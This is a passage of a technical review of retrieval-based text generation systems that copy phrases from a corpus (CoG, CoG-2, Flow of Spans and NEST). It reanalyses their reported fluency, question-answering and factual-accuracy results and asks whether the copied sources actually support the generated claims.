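where $q$ is the vector of the prefix, $p$ is the vector of the correct phrase in its source document, $P$ contains all the phrases in that document, and $V$ is the vocabulary, with a vector $v_w$ for each token. The fraction is the probability of the correct phrase among these candidates. The loss is close to zero when that probability is close to one, and grows as it falls.

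For the prefix "Harrison", training raises the score of "recorded the album in London" relative to every other phrase in the same source document. It also lowers the relative score of the vocabulary token "recorded", although that token would also be a good continuation. The researchers add the standard next-token prediction loss so that CoG can still write one token at a time.

### Fluency and human preference

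Lan and colleagues trained CoG and three other systems on WikiText-103. Each system received the first 32 tokens of a test text and generated another 128. MAUVE scores depend on how researchers set up the measure, so the scores below can be compared with each other but not with scores from other experiments. The last two columns are for random sampling.

| System | MAUVE, greedy search | MAUVE, random sampling | Diversity | Seconds |
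|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned GPT-2 | 19.87 | 23.43 | 93.22% | 1.48 |
| kNN-LM | 19.92 | 22.50 | 95.80% | 10.42 |
| RETRO | 21.19 | 22.86 | 91.19% | 4.51 |
| CoG | 26.01 | 26.14 | 89.07% | 1.54 |

CoG had the highest MAUVE score with both methods. It was about as fast as GPT-2, because copying several tokens in one step makes up for the extra work of scoring phrases. The timing excludes encoding the documents, which is done in advance. CoG has 248 million parameters, twice as many as GPT-2, because it includes a phrase encoder.

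Diversity measures how little a text repeats itself. It is the share of two-token runs that are distinct, multiplied by the corresponding shares for three-token and four-token runs. With random sampling, CoG's shares were about 93%, 97% and 99%, which multiply to 89%, slightly lower than the other systems' scores. With greedy search, which often makes language models repeat themselves, CoG scored 43%, compared with 22% for GPT-2.

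Three human graders also compared CoG's continuations with GPT-2's for 100 prompts. They preferred CoG's text in 48% of cases and GPT-2's in 28%, and had no preference in the rest. If the two systems were equally good, a gap this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time.

None of these tests measured whether the text was true or whether the sources supported it. The graders judged how fluent, varied and interesting the text was, and MAUVE gives higher scores to text copied from human writers. A continuation could score well on all of these measures and still contain a mismatched pair of wind speeds.

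### Swapping the collection without retraining

Since CoG's phrases are stored outside the model, an operator can replace them without further training. Lan and colleagues tested this on English legal texts by giving the version of CoG trained on Wikipedia articles a collection of legal documents to copy from. With random sampling, it had a MAUVE score of 28.14, compared with 26.85 for a GPT-2 model further trained on the same documents and 25.21 for one without that training. CoG's lead over the model with legal training is therefore 1.29 points, not 2.93 as the paper's text states, which is its lead over the model without it.

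Other results make this advantage less certain. With greedy search, CoG scored 21.31 and the model with legal training scored 23.00. Human graders preferred CoG's text by 52% to 36%, but with 100 prompts a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in nine. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison in *Generation with Dynamic Vocabulary* while testing their own system. On the legal texts with random sampling, CoG scored 24.45, slightly below the 25.12 of the model with legal training. They retrieved 512 documents per prompt instead of 1,024, which may have put CoG at a disadvantage. On WikiText-103, they also found a smaller lead for CoG, 25.96 against 25.05.

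When Lan and colleagues replaced the WikiText-103 documents with a larger collection of Wikipedia articles, containing over 3 billion words, CoG's MAUVE score on WikiText-103 rose from 26.14 to 26.97 with random sampling but fell from 26.01 to 24.68 with greedy search. With random sampling, swapping documents still worked better than giving GPT-2 extra training on the larger collection, which lowered its score from 23.43 to 21.31.

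More recent work suggests that the benefit of swapping collections depends on the model. *Flow of Spans* (Xue, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 32.17 on the same legal test for a newer model that also copies phrases. *Kathleen Writes* (Fountzoulas, 2026) found no benefit from unfamiliar phrases in a model with just 3 million parameters. The study scored text by its statistical distance from human writing, with human text at 1.0. Inserting phrases from the model's training corpus improved the score from 1.49 to 1.18, but phrases from an equally large collection new to the model left it at 1.46. Fountzoulas attributes this to the model's small size. The system also differs from CoG, so the result is a reason for caution about swapping collections in very small models.

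Swapping the collection changes which documents CoG can copy from and link to. As with RETRO, removing a document doesn't erase what the model learned in training, so CoG could still write the same words one token at a time from its vocabulary, without linking them to a source.

### Repetition and speed in a later comparison

Cao and colleagues, including one of CoG's designers, later compared CoG with their own phrase-retrieval system, using longer prompts of 128 tokens from a more varied collection of texts. CoG scored 55.04% on diversity, compared with 78.72% for a fine-tuned GPT-2, and they report that CoG often wrote similar, meaningless sentences.

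This is much lower than the 89% in the original paper, but Liu and colleagues measured 92.50% with random sampling on WikiText-103 and 32.41% with greedy search. How much CoG repeats itself therefore depends heavily on how it picks phrases, and perhaps on the kind of text.

Cao and colleagues also found that CoG took 4.4 times as long as GPT-2, whereas Lan and colleagues and Liu and colleagues found the two about equally fast. Cao and colleagues attribute CoG's slowness to the time it spends extracting every phrase from the retrieved documents and computing a probability for each. Their own system searches an index of phrases directly, without retrieving documents first. They also tested both systems on questions with known answers, which Lan and colleagues had not done.

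## Phrase retrieval from a whole corpus and its accuracy tests

Cao and colleagues built a system that picks each piece of text from one large index of phrases, without first searching for documents as CoG does. They did not name it, but Liu and colleagues call it CoG-2. Its scores on questions with known answers are evidence on whether copying phrases makes a system's writing more accurate.

### What the index contains

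Cao and colleagues split a March 2022 copy of English Wikipedia into about 29.5 million passages of up to 128 words and took 137 million phrases from them. They encoded the phrases with DensePhrases, which they left unchanged, so they had to compute the phrase vectors only once. They trained only the prefix encoder, a GPT-2 model, on MiniPile, a varied collection of texts. As in CoG, the ordinary vocabulary tokens are also candidates.

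The index averages fewer than five phrases per passage, although a full 128-word passage contains over 1,100 runs of two to ten words. Three rules account for most of the filtering. A phrase must have two to ten words. It must be a grammatical unit according to a parser, a program that works out sentence structure, so "a powerful message" qualifies but "sends a powerful" doesn't. It must also be neither too common nor too rare. Every occurrence of a phrase has its own entry, so dropping the most common 1% of phrases halved the number of entries. Those phrases, such as "as well as", mean little by themselves.

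Because the index omits the rarest phrases, CoG-2 has to spell them out from vocabulary tokens, which have no source. Cao and colleagues regard these phrases as having little practical use, but they can include unusual names and technical terms, which are often what a reader most wants to check.

### How the model learns which phrase to choose

Each training example needs a prefix, the phrase that should follow it, and one particular copy of that phrase in a document. In CoG, the copy can come from any similar document as long as the wording matches. Cao and colleagues instead use a word-matching search to find ten candidate copies of each phrase, then use the DensePhrases encoder to pick the one whose meaning in context is closest to the original.

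This makes the source more likely to be about something related, but it doesn't guarantee that the source supports the generated text. In the paper's example, "Flag burning sends a powerful message", one of the copies shown comes from a passage about a song that sends a powerful message through its lyrics, so a reader who followed that link would learn nothing about flag burning.

The parser's phrases are only a starting point. In a second stage, called self-reinforcement, the model revises its own training targets:

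1. For each prefix in the training text, the model retrieves its 128 highest-scoring phrases from the whole index.
2. The procedure keeps those that match the words that really come next.
3. The best-scoring match becomes the new target. If nothing matches, the old target stays.

In the paper's example, the prefix is "Go right for the top when you" and the text continues "want to make things happen". The initial target might be "want". If the model retrieves "want", "want to", "want to make things happen", "need" and "can", the first three are valid because they match the text, and the longest becomes the target if the model scores it highest. Retrieved phrases that don't match, such as "need", serve as wrong answers in later training. The model's score also determines which copy of a phrase to use, so the revised source is the copy that is easiest for the model to retrieve, whether or not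 it supports the sentence.

Self-reinforcement greatly improved the quality of CoG-2's free text, as measured by MAUVE. The score was 7.86 without this stage, 64.49 after one round and 81.58 after two. Accuracy on questions hardly changed, and on OpenbookQA, a set of elementary science questions, it fell from 37.07% to 36.27%. The version with the lowest MAUVE score therefore had the highest OpenbookQA score, which is a reason not to treat question scores as a guide to the accuracy of free text.

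### Adding up the ways to cut a text

CoG-2 answers a multiple-choice question by computing how probable each option is and picking the most probable one, without generating any text. For an ordinary language model, an option's probability is usually computed by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. CoG-2 can produce the same words in several ways, so Cao and colleagues add up the probabilities of each way.

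Take "The Moon rises", with made-up figures, and suppose that the index contains "The Moon" and "The Moon rises" but not "Moon rises".

| Path | Calculation | Probability | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The", then "Moon", then "rises" | 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.2 | 0.001 | 15% |
| "The Moon", then "rises" | 0.0075 × 0.2 | 0.0015 | 23% |
| "The Moon rises" | 0.004 | 0.004 | 62% |

The total is 0.0065, and 85% of it comes from paths that use a phrase. An ordinary model has only the first path.

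The number of possible paths doubles with every extra token, so a 20-token text can have more than 500,000. Fortunately, there is a shortcut. Let $A_j$ be the total probability of all the ways to produce the first *j* tokens, with $A_0 = 1$. Then

$$A_j = \sum_{i<j} A_i \; p(x_{i+1} \ldots x_j \mid x_1 \ldots x_i)$$

where the last factor is the probability of choosing the piece from token *i* + 1 to token *j* in one step. In the example, $A_1$ is 0.1. $A_2$ is 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.0075 = 0.0125, and $A_3$ is 0.0125 × 0.2 + 0.004 = 0.0065, the same total as before. For 20 tokens, this takes at most 210 terms.

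The shortcut works because CoG-2, like CoG, treats copied phrases as ordinary tokens when it encodes the prefix. After "The Moon", the probability of "rises" is 0.2 whether the model copied those two words as one phrase or wrote them separately.

The idea of adding up segmentations is older than phrase retrieval. *Between words and characters* (2021), a survey of how models divide text, describes a vocabulary that contains "cat", "at" and "foster cat", so that a model can build "my foster cat" in several ways. Ordinary models can also split text in several ways, such as "Tokens" into "Tok" and "ens" or into "Tok", "en" and "s". Their predictions depend on the split, so the shortcut fails. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (Geh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proved that computing the exact sum for such models is as hard as a class of counting problems with no known efficient solution.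 In practice, people use one split and ignore the others. *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) estimated that including the others changes the logarithm of a text's probability by no more than 0.5% in most cases.

Summing probabilities to score an option matters a great deal for CoG-2, and it makes the sources of an answer less clear. The system follows one path when it writes, and each phrase it copies has one source, but the probability of an option can come from several phrases and the vocabulary at once, as in kNN-LM.

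### Five sets of questions

Cao and colleagues used five existing sets of multiple-choice questions. They removed every question whose options were all single words, because phrases could play no part in those. The paper doesn't give the number of questions that remained, but its percentages fit the approximate counts in the table. The table also gives the standard error for CoG-2, estimated from these counts, in percentage points. The standard error is how much a score typically differs from its true value because the test has a limited number of questions.

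| Question set | Questions (estimated) | Guessing | Fine-tuned GPT-2 | CoG | CoG-2 without phrases | CoG-2 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 375 | 25% | 23.47% | 35.47% | 23.73% | 36.27% | 2.5 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 995 | about 25% | 23.92% | 27.24% | 22.51% | 28.27% | 1.4 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 730 | varies | 29.73% | 34.11% | 28.63% | 34.27% | 1.8 |
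| MedMCQA (medicine) | 3,512 | about 25% | 28.33% | 29.07% | 27.42% | 29.44% | 0.8 |
| Med-USMILE (US medical exams) | 1,141 | 25% | 24.19% | 25.07% | 24.80% | 25.69% | 1.3 |

OpenbookQA and Med-USMILE have four options per question, so guessing scores 25% on average. Most questions in ARC-Challenge and MedMCQA also have four options, but the number varies in TruthfulQA.

The OpenbookQA result stands out because CoG-2 scored almost 13 points more than GPT-2, nearly four times the standard error of the difference. When Cao and colleagues removed the phrases, leaving only vocabulary tokens, the score fell to 23.73%. GPT-2 did no better than guessing, so the comparison is with a model that couldn't do the task.

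The other results are much weaker. The gains of 4 to 5 points on ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA are about twice the standard error of the difference, which is suggestive but not conclusive. On MedMCQA, CoG-2 was clearly better than guessing, but so was GPT-2. On Med-USMILE, CoG-2 was only 0.7 points above chance, well within the sampling error. CoG-2's lead over CoG is also tiny, about three questions on OpenbookQA.

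Cao and colleagues then tried other indexes without retraining the model. Putting back the phrases they had filtered out tripled the index and raised the model's score on TruthfulQA from 34.27% to 39.59% and on Med-USMILE from 25.69% to 27.87%, but lowered its score on ARC-Challenge from 28.27% to 27.14%. With a small index of 3 million phrases from medical text, the model scored 29.50% on MedMCQA and 26.38% on Med-USMILE. Both scores are slightly higher than with the much larger Wikipedia index, but the differences are too small to distinguish from chance.

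### Whether the scoring favours wording in the index

Phrase paths can raise an option's probability only if the index contains a phrase from it. In the example above, they raised the probability of "The Moon rises" from 0.001 to 0.0065. A rival sentence with the same token-by-token probability but no phrase in the index would stay at 0.001 and rank lower.

This advantage is sometimes justified, because a phrase's vector depends on the text around it. Cao and colleagues describe a medical question about a 16-year-old girl who has no friends, avoids family dinners, prefers to read alone and shows little emotion. The correct diagnosis is schizoid personality disorder. At the end of the question, CoG-2 retrieved that phrase from a passage that describes the disorder as involving a lack of interest in social relationships, a solitary lifestyle and emotional coldness. The passage supports the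 answer, and a doctor could check that it does.

But an option could also win simply because it is a stock expression that appears in Wikipedia. The accuracy score doesn't separate these cases, and neither does removing all the phrases, because that removes the relevant passages and the extra paths together.

Evidence from ordinary models suggests that the scoring method could matter a lot, particularly on OpenbookQA. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, point out that a model divides its probability among all the ways to express an idea. If the correct option is worded unusually, it can lose to a wrong option with a common wording. In their example, someone wants to submerge himself in water, and the correct option is "Whirlpool bath". The model gives much of the probability to "Bathtub", which is a good answer but isn't one of the options.

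Their remedy is to divide each option's probability after the question by its probability after a neutral phrase such as "the answer is". This measures how much the question raises the option's probability. For a GPT-3 model with 2.7 billion parameters, the change raised accuracy from 17.2% to 42.8% on OpenbookQA and from 21.6% to 30.5% on ARC-Challenge, without retrieval or further training. When the model ranked the OpenbookQA options without seeing the question, it was right 10% of the time, far less often than by guessing. The most common wording in that test is therefore usually wrong, and almost any change that helps longer or less common options could improve the score.

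CoG-2's gains follow a similar pattern, with a large improvement on OpenbookQA and a smaller one on ARC-Challenge. CoG, which also copies phrases, improved by nearly as much. The other two retrieval systems, kNN-LM and RETRO, build an option token by token and so have no phrase paths. They scored 22.93% and 26.13% on OpenbookQA, close to guessing. These results don't prove that scoring caused the improvement, since phrases may also be a better way to use what Wikipedia contains, but they do make the improvement weak evidence of better knowledge.

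Summing over token splits alone probably can't explain a gain of 13 points. Geh and colleagues included alternative splits when three ordinary models answered OpenbookQA questions, and tuned the number of splits for the best result. Accuracy rose by 0.76 points for Gemma, 2.33 for Llama 2 and 5.69 for Mamba, a small model that still scored below chance. In CoG-2, however, a separate phrase encoder scores the extra paths, and they can outweigh the token path, as in the Moon example.

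A single good match seems to be enough. When Cao and colleagues reduced the number of retrieved candidates from 128 to one, OpenbookQA accuracy rose slightly, to 36.80%. This would make the reason for an answer easier to inspect, because a reader could look at one passage instead of a long list. Cao and colleagues don't report two experiments that would help to settle whether the passage matters. One would rank the options without the question, as Holtzman and colleagues did, to see whether the index already ranks the correct ones higher. The other would give each phrase a vector from an unrelated context.

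### The quality of free text

For free writing, each system received the first 128 tokens of a MiniPile test document and wrote another 128.

| System | MAUVE | Diversity | Time relative to GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 without fine-tuning | 69.68 | 83.14% | 1.00 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2 | 42.61 | 78.72% | 1.00 |
| kNN-LM | 13.07 | 88.10% | 6.29 |
| RETRO | 62.39 | 80.96% | 1.51 |
| CoG | 52.27 | 55.04% | 4.40 |
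| CoG-2 | 81.58 | 76.26% | 1.29 |

The paper's summary compares CoG-2's score of 81.58 with the fine-tuned GPT-2's 42.61, a gap of 39 points. Much of this gap comes from a formatting problem. The fine-tuned model wrote "References" or "External Links" headings, like those at the end of a Wikipedia article, in 27% of its outputs. Without those outputs, it scored 60.23. GPT-2 without fine-tuning scored 69.68, so CoG-2 still has a substantial lead of about 12 points over the better baseline.

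People also rated 100 continuations from three of the systems on a scale from 1 (bad) to 4 (very good).

| System | Fluency | Coherence | Informativeness | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 without fine-tuning | 2.91 | 2.33 | 2.35 | 3.00 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2 | 2.81 | 2.37 | 2.40 | 2.79 |
| CoG-2 | 2.95 | 2.70 | 2.67 | 3.02 |

CoG-2 did best in coherence and informativeness, and about as well as the original GPT-2 in fluency and grammar. Cao and colleagues note that its text often contained specialized terms, while GPT-2's did not. Such terms can make a text seem more informative even when its statements are false, and the raters weren't asked to check facts.

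### How much of the text has a source

CoG-2 controls how often it copies by discarding any phrase with a probability below a threshold, normally 0.4. With a higher threshold, more of the text comes from vocabulary tokens. Cao and colleagues varied the threshold and recorded the "token rate", the proportion of single tokens used in generation.

Text quality was best at a token rate of about 0.89. With more copying, the system was faster but wrote worse text. A badly chosen phrase does more damage than a badly chosen token because it puts several wrong words into the prefix at once, which makes the model's later choices worse.

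At the best setting, most of the output still has no source. The share that does depends on what the token rate counts, which is unclear from the paper. If it counts words of output, the attribution ratio is about 11%. If it counts steps, the ratio is higher, because a single step can add a phrase of several tokens. Assuming an average of three tokens per phrase, 100 steps would produce 89 vocabulary tokens and 33 copied ones, for an attribution ratio of 27%. In both cases, a reader would find links on scattered phrases separated by long stretches of generated text. A verb, a negation or a date in that text could change the meaning of the copied phrases on either side.

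CoG-2's text also scored well on MAUVE when the model used no phrases. Training it to retrieve phrases had apparently improved its choice of tokens too. Cao and colleagues add that this text was less factual than text written with phrases. This claim matters most for the value of copying, but they give no figure for it and describe no test. They also didn't measure whether the source of a copied phrase supported the sentence around it.

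### Training on many segmentations

CoG and CoG-2 each learn from one way of dividing a training sentence at a time. Xue and colleagues argue that this biases a model towards the chosen division and teaches it little about the others. Their system, Flow of Spans (FoSS), retrieves 1,024 documents and copies spans of two to eight tokens from them. It has much the same architecture as CoG but is trained differently.

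FoSS first divides each training document in several ways. Its algorithm sometimes stops at random before reaching the longest match, which CoG's algorithm always takes, so different passes can divide the same document differently. In the earlier example, "Harrison recorded the album in London and Bombay", other documents contained "recorded the album in London" and "London and Bombay". CoG's algorithm took the first phrase, and the remaining "and Bombay" was too short to count as a phrase. On some passes, FoSS's algorithm could stop at "recorded the album in" and then take "London and Bombay" whole.

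FoSS then trains as a generative flow network, or GFlowNet. Such a network learns to produce each possible result with a probability proportional to a reward:

$$\sum_{\text{paths } \tau \text{ to } x} P(\tau) \;\propto\; R(x)$$

The left side is the sum over segmentations that CoG-2 uses for scoring, and $R(x)$ is the reward for the finished text *x*. A text with a reward of 0.6 should appear three times as often as one with a reward of 0.2, regardless of how many ways each can be built. After the first pass through the data, about 80% of the training examples are texts that the model has just assembled, so training also includes combinations that the training documents don't contain.

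The reward used to train FoSS combines the probability that an ordinary language model gives to the text with a score from a model trained to tell human writing from machine writing. Neither score measures whether a statement is true or whether a source supports it, so FoSS learns to combine spans into natural prose without being rewarded for accuracy.

On WikiText-103 with random sampling, FoSS had a MAUVE score of 31.65, compared with 26.14 for CoG and 23.43 for a fine-tuned GPT-2. With GPT-4 as the judge, FoSS's text won 42% of comparisons with CoG's and lost 27%. A version of FoSS trained without any spans had a MAUVE score of 29.61, so the copied spans account for only about 2 of the 8 points by which FoSS beat GPT-2, and most of the improvement came from the new training method.

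Xue and colleagues also tested FoSS on the five question sets, again summing over paths. FoSS scored 26.20% on OpenbookQA, against 22.71% for the fine-tuned GPT-2. That was the largest gain on any of the sets, but the score is only about half a standard error above guessing. FoSS scored 25.27% on Med-USMILE, and on MedMCQA it was slightly behind CoG, with 27.44% against 27.55%.

### Two very different scores for CoG

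The two papers disagree sharply about how well CoG does on OpenbookQA.

| System | OpenbookQA score in Cao and colleagues | OpenbookQA score in Xue and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 without fine-tuning | 22.67% | 22.67% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2 | 23.47% | 22.71% |
| CoG | 35.47% | 24.29% |
| The paper's own system | 36.27% | 26.20% |

An 11-point gap for the same system is more than three times the standard error of the difference, so the limited number of questions is unlikely to explain it. Lan and colleagues tested CoG only on text generation, so there is no original score to compare these results with.

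The questions may well be the same. Xue and colleagues say they used the full test set of 500 and don't mention removing any. But 22.67% isn't a possible score on 500 questions, since 113 correct answers make 22.6% and 114 make 22.8%. A score of 85 out of 375 does round to 22.67%, so they may have used the filtered questions, or copied this figure from the earlier paper.

The corpus is a more promising explanation. Cao and colleagues took phrases from the whole of English Wikipedia, about 3 billion words. Xue and colleagues trained their models on WikiText-103, about 100 million words, but don't name the corpus that CoG searched in the question tests. If it was WikiText-103, far fewer options would have had matching phrases, and the scores would have stayed close to those of GPT-2. Tripling CoG-2's index raised its OpenbookQA score by less than a point, which is some evidence against this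 explanation, but cutting a corpus to a thirtieth of its size could have a much larger effect.

The training text also differed. CoG-2 was trained on MiniPile, which is more varied than WikiText-103, and the CoG it was compared with may have been trained on MiniPile too. But pretraining seems to matter little, since CoG still scored 34.13% when Cao and colleagues trained it from random weights.

Scoring details could also have a large effect. CoG normally applies a softmax to nearly a million phrases at each step, which can leave each one with very little probability. CoG-2 applies it to its best 128 candidates, so a matching phrase gets a larger share. Neither paper explains how it handled this for CoG. Small differences in setup can evidently change CoG's results on other tests too. Lan and colleagues reported a MAUVE score of 26.01 for CoG on WikiText-103 with greedy search, while Liu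 and colleagues measured 21.61.

The disagreement also casts doubt on CoG-2's result. In Cao and colleagues' tests, CoG and CoG-2 scored about three questions apart on OpenbookQA, so whatever raised CoG's score to 35.47% may have raised CoG-2's as well. Liu and colleagues left CoG-2 out of their comparison because no code was available, and Xue and colleagues didn't test it either.

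## NEST, where a chat model checks copied spans

CoG and CoG-2 need special training before they can copy phrases. NEST, short for Nearest Neighbor Speculative Decoding, adds copying to a finished chat model without further training. Li and colleagues, mostly at Meta, tested it on the Llama-2-Chat models. They measured how much of the output came from the corpus and how many of its claims Wikipedia supported, so the two can be compared directly.

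### Searching for passages, then for tokens

NEST's corpus is a 2021 copy of Wikipedia, split into about 33 million passages of fewer than 200 tokens. For each prompt, NEST combines a vector search with the word-matching method BM25 and keeps the 40 best passages. It runs them through the chat model to build a small temporary datastore like kNN-LM's and retrieves the 1,024 nearest entries at every step.

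This saves a lot of space because NEST never stores a vector for every token in Wikipedia. Its two passage indexes take up about 12 gigabytes, whereas kNN-LM needed 200 gigabytes for the much smaller WikiText-103. Li and colleagues also expect the passage search to filter out misleading matches, where a similar run of words appears in an irrelevant text. But NEST can copy only from those 40 passages, which it chooses before the model has written anything.

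### Deciding when to copy

Like kNN-LM, NEST mixes the model's distribution with the retrieved one, but here the interpolation weight λ multiplies the model's distribution and 1 − λ the retrieved one. A high λ therefore means less retrieval. NEST recalculates it at every step:

$$\lambda = \sigma\!\left(\frac{d_{\min}/d_{\max} - \alpha}{\tau}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $d_{\min}$ is the distance to the nearest of the 1,024 entries and $d_{\max}$ the distance to the farthest. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. For tasks that use Wikipedia, Li and colleagues set α to 0.3 and τ to 0.1.

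Suppose the text so far is "George Harrison's first solo album came out in November". The model gives "1968" a probability of 0.2, the retrieved entries give it 0.9, and it is the most likely token in the mixture.

| Distance ratio | λ (weight of the model) | Weight of the retrieved entries | Probability of "1968" | What NEST proposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | σ(1) ≈ 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.39 | "1968" alone |
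| 0.2 | σ(−1) ≈ 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.71 | "1968" and the words after it in the source |

NEST always starts with a single token from the mixture, whereas CoG scores whole phrases from the outset. If λ is above a threshold δ, set to 0.5, NEST adds only that token. Otherwise, it finds the token's best-matching occurrence in the passages and proposes a span of 64 tokens from there. Taking consecutive words from one place avoids a problem of kNN-LM, in which neighbouring words can come from unrelated documents.

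The ratio measures how clearly the nearest entry stands out from the other retrieved entries, not whether any of them is relevant. If all 40 passages describe the wrong George Harrison, one entry can still be much nearer than the rest, and NEST will copy from it.

### Checking the copied span

The check comes from speculative decoding, a method for speeding up large language models. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, which takes much less time than generating them one by one. The standard rule compares the two models' probabilities for each drafted token and rejects tokens at random so that the final text follows the large model's distribution exactly.

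NEST can't apply this rule because a span from Wikipedia doesn't come with a small model's probabilities. It compares each copied token with the most likely token in the mixture instead:

$$P(\text{accept } w) = \min\!\left(1,\; \frac{p(w)}{\gamma \cdot \max_{w'} p(w')}\right)$$

Here *p* is the probability in the mixture. A smaller γ makes the check more lenient. With γ = 0.05, if the most likely token has a probability of 0.5, a token with a probability of 0.01 is accepted with probability 0.01 / (0.05 × 0.5) = 0.4. In the experiments, Li and colleagues used a fixed cutoff instead of chance and rejected every token whose acceptance probability was 0.5 or less, so they would have rejected this one.

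NEST discards the rest of the span at the first rejection and picks a replacement token from the mixture. If all 64 tokens pass, it keeps copying from the source until a token fails. It then blocks the copied text so that it doesn't copy the same sentence again.

The check is much stricter for some models than for others. The last column shows the probability that a copied token had to exceed if the most likely token had a probability of 0.5.

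| System | γ for tasks that use Wikipedia | Minimum probability |
|---|---|---|
| NEST with the 7-billion-parameter model | 0.0005 | 0.000125 |
| NEST with the 13-billion-parameter model | 0.005 | 0.00125 |
| NEST with the 70-billion-parameter model | 0.05 | 0.0125 |
| NEST with passages in the prompt, all sizes | 0.5 | 0.125 |

Li and colleagues chose these values because they worked best in preliminary tests. They observe that stronger models benefit from rejecting more. With the smallest model, the check was very weak, since a copied word could pass even if its probability was only about one in 8,000.

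The check also depends on the retrieved text, because the mixture includes the retrieved distribution. Once NEST has copied a few words from a passage, the next words of that passage are likely to be among the nearest entries, which raises their probability. Even a strict check would test only whether the words are a plausible continuation, so a sentence about another musician's career can easily pass.

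### Accuracy on biographies

In the main accuracy test, each system wrote short biographies of 500 people, and Li and colleagues scored the biographies with an automated version of FActScore. For in-context retrieval, the model received the three best passages in its prompt. The table gives the score and, in brackets, the average number of facts per biography.

| System | 7 billion | 13 billion | 70 billion |
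|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat alone | 27.2% (71) | 28.8% (50) | 34.2% (59) |
| With kNN-LM | 30.6% (60) | 31.1% (46) | 36.1% (54) |
| With NEST | 38.9% (58) | 35.7% (47) | 41.6% (56) |
| With in-context retrieval | 56.5% (67) | 59.1% (51) | 52.9% (42) |
| With NEST and in-context retrieval | 55.1% (58) | 58.4% (52) | 59.2% (54) |

NEST raised the score by 7 to 12 points and did better than kNN-LM at every model size. Putting passages in the prompt raised it by 19 to 30 points. Combining NEST with passages in the prompt made little difference for the smaller models but added 6 points for the largest.

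That last gain is hard to interpret. Li and colleagues say that the largest model scored poorly with in-context retrieval because it wrote less, and FActScore penalizes short answers. According to the documentation for the FActScore software by Min and colleagues, the penalty normally applies only to answers with fewer than ten facts, or about two sentences. The model averaged 42 facts, so the explanation works only if a fair number of its answers were far shorter than average. The paper doesn't report how many answers were that short.

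Multiplying each score by the number of facts gives a rough count of supported facts per biography. For the largest model, the count is about 20 without retrieval, 23 with NEST, 22 with in-context retrieval and 32 with both. In-context retrieval alone seems to have helped mainly by cutting unsupported claims, from about 39 to 20, while combining it with NEST produced more supported ones.

The automated checker may also underrate systems that copy. It accepts a fact only if two separate methods both find support for it, and one of them uses NPM, the model that fills blanks from a corpus. Min and colleagues found that the checker's scores for InstructGPT and ChatGPT were within 1.4 points of those from human annotators. But it gave PerplexityAI, which often copies search results, 61.6%, while the annotators gave it 71.5%. If the checker made a similar error here, retrieval would help more than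 the table suggests. Correcting that error would not necessarily close the gap between NEST and in-context retrieval, since both can repeat Wikipedia's wording.

### How much of the text came from Wikipedia

Li and colleagues also report the attribution ratio (the share of generated tokens taken from the corpus) and the average length of an unbroken run of tokens from the same document. The table shows these figures for biographies next to the FActScore results.

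| System | Attribution ratio | Average run, in tokens | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEST, 7 billion | 95.5% | 27.9 | 38.9% |
| NEST, 13 billion | 53.9% | 10.6 | 35.7% |
| NEST, 70 billion | 58.6% | 7.0 | 41.6% |
| NEST with in-context retrieval, 7 billion | 50.3% | 5.1 | 55.1% |
| NEST with in-context retrieval, 13 billion | 48.5% | 5.9 | 58.4% |
| NEST with in-context retrieval, 70 billion | 80.7% | 11.0 | 59.2% |

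The smallest model took nearly all its words from Wikipedia, in runs longer than a typical sentence, yet the checker found support in Wikipedia for only 39% of its claims. For models given passages in their prompts that wrote freely, with no traced words, it found support for between 53% and 59%.

The two figures for the smallest model may come from different sets of biographies. Li and colleagues don't specify which biographies they used to measure the attribution ratio. On their validation set, a separate group of people used for tuning, the same system had a FActScore of 46.8%. If they measured the ratio on that set, the fairer comparison is 95.5% against 46.8%, which still leaves more than half the claims unsupported. The check appears to be equally lenient in both cases (γ = 0.0005).

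Li and colleagues describe NEST's references as accurate because the text comes directly from the corpus. The references do correctly identify where the copied text came from, but the FActScore results show that the sources don't always support the claims in the output.

Li and colleagues added NEST's components one at a time to the smallest model and measured the results on the validation set. This is a better test of the effect of copying than comparing models of different sizes, because those models also differ in ability and settings.

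| Version | FActScore |
|---|---|
| kNN-LM with passage search | 34.8% |
| Plus a λ that changes at each step | 41.6% |
| Plus copying of spans | 41.6% |
| Plus the acceptance check | 46.8% |

Copying spans instead of single tokens made the text easier to trace but left accuracy unchanged. The accuracy gains came from adjusting the weight of retrieval at each step and from being able to reject part of a span. When Li and colleagues lowered γ in a test on the largest model, the average proposed span grew from 5 to 35 tokens, but accuracy was best at an intermediate γ of around 0.05, which suggests that too much copying does harm.

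The attribution ratio is also a poor measure of influence, because it includes words that the model would have written anyway. This probably matters most when the model has passages in its prompt. In that setting, the largest model took 80.7% of its words from the corpus despite a much stricter check. It might well have written many of those words without copying them, because its prompt contained some of the same text.

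### Why copied biographies can be wrong

The most likely cause is that NEST copies from passages about other people. Li and colleagues acknowledge that errors in either search can lead to false output, but they don't break down the mistakes by type. The design makes this kind of error easy, particularly in text about people who aren't famous. A short Wikipedia article may fill only two or three of the 40 passages, so most will come from other articles. NEST also blocks text it has already used, so it can soon run out of passages about the right person and must then copy any further spans from the others. A sentence such as "He retired in 1998", copied from another man's article, would then read as a claim about the subject.

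PerplexityAI had a similar problem. Min and colleagues found that it often copied search results that had little to do with the person in question. Of the facts that lowered its score, annotators had marked 57% as irrelevant, and the rest were unsupported. Its score was also about half as high for the people mentioned least often in training text as for those mentioned most, even though it could search for all of them.

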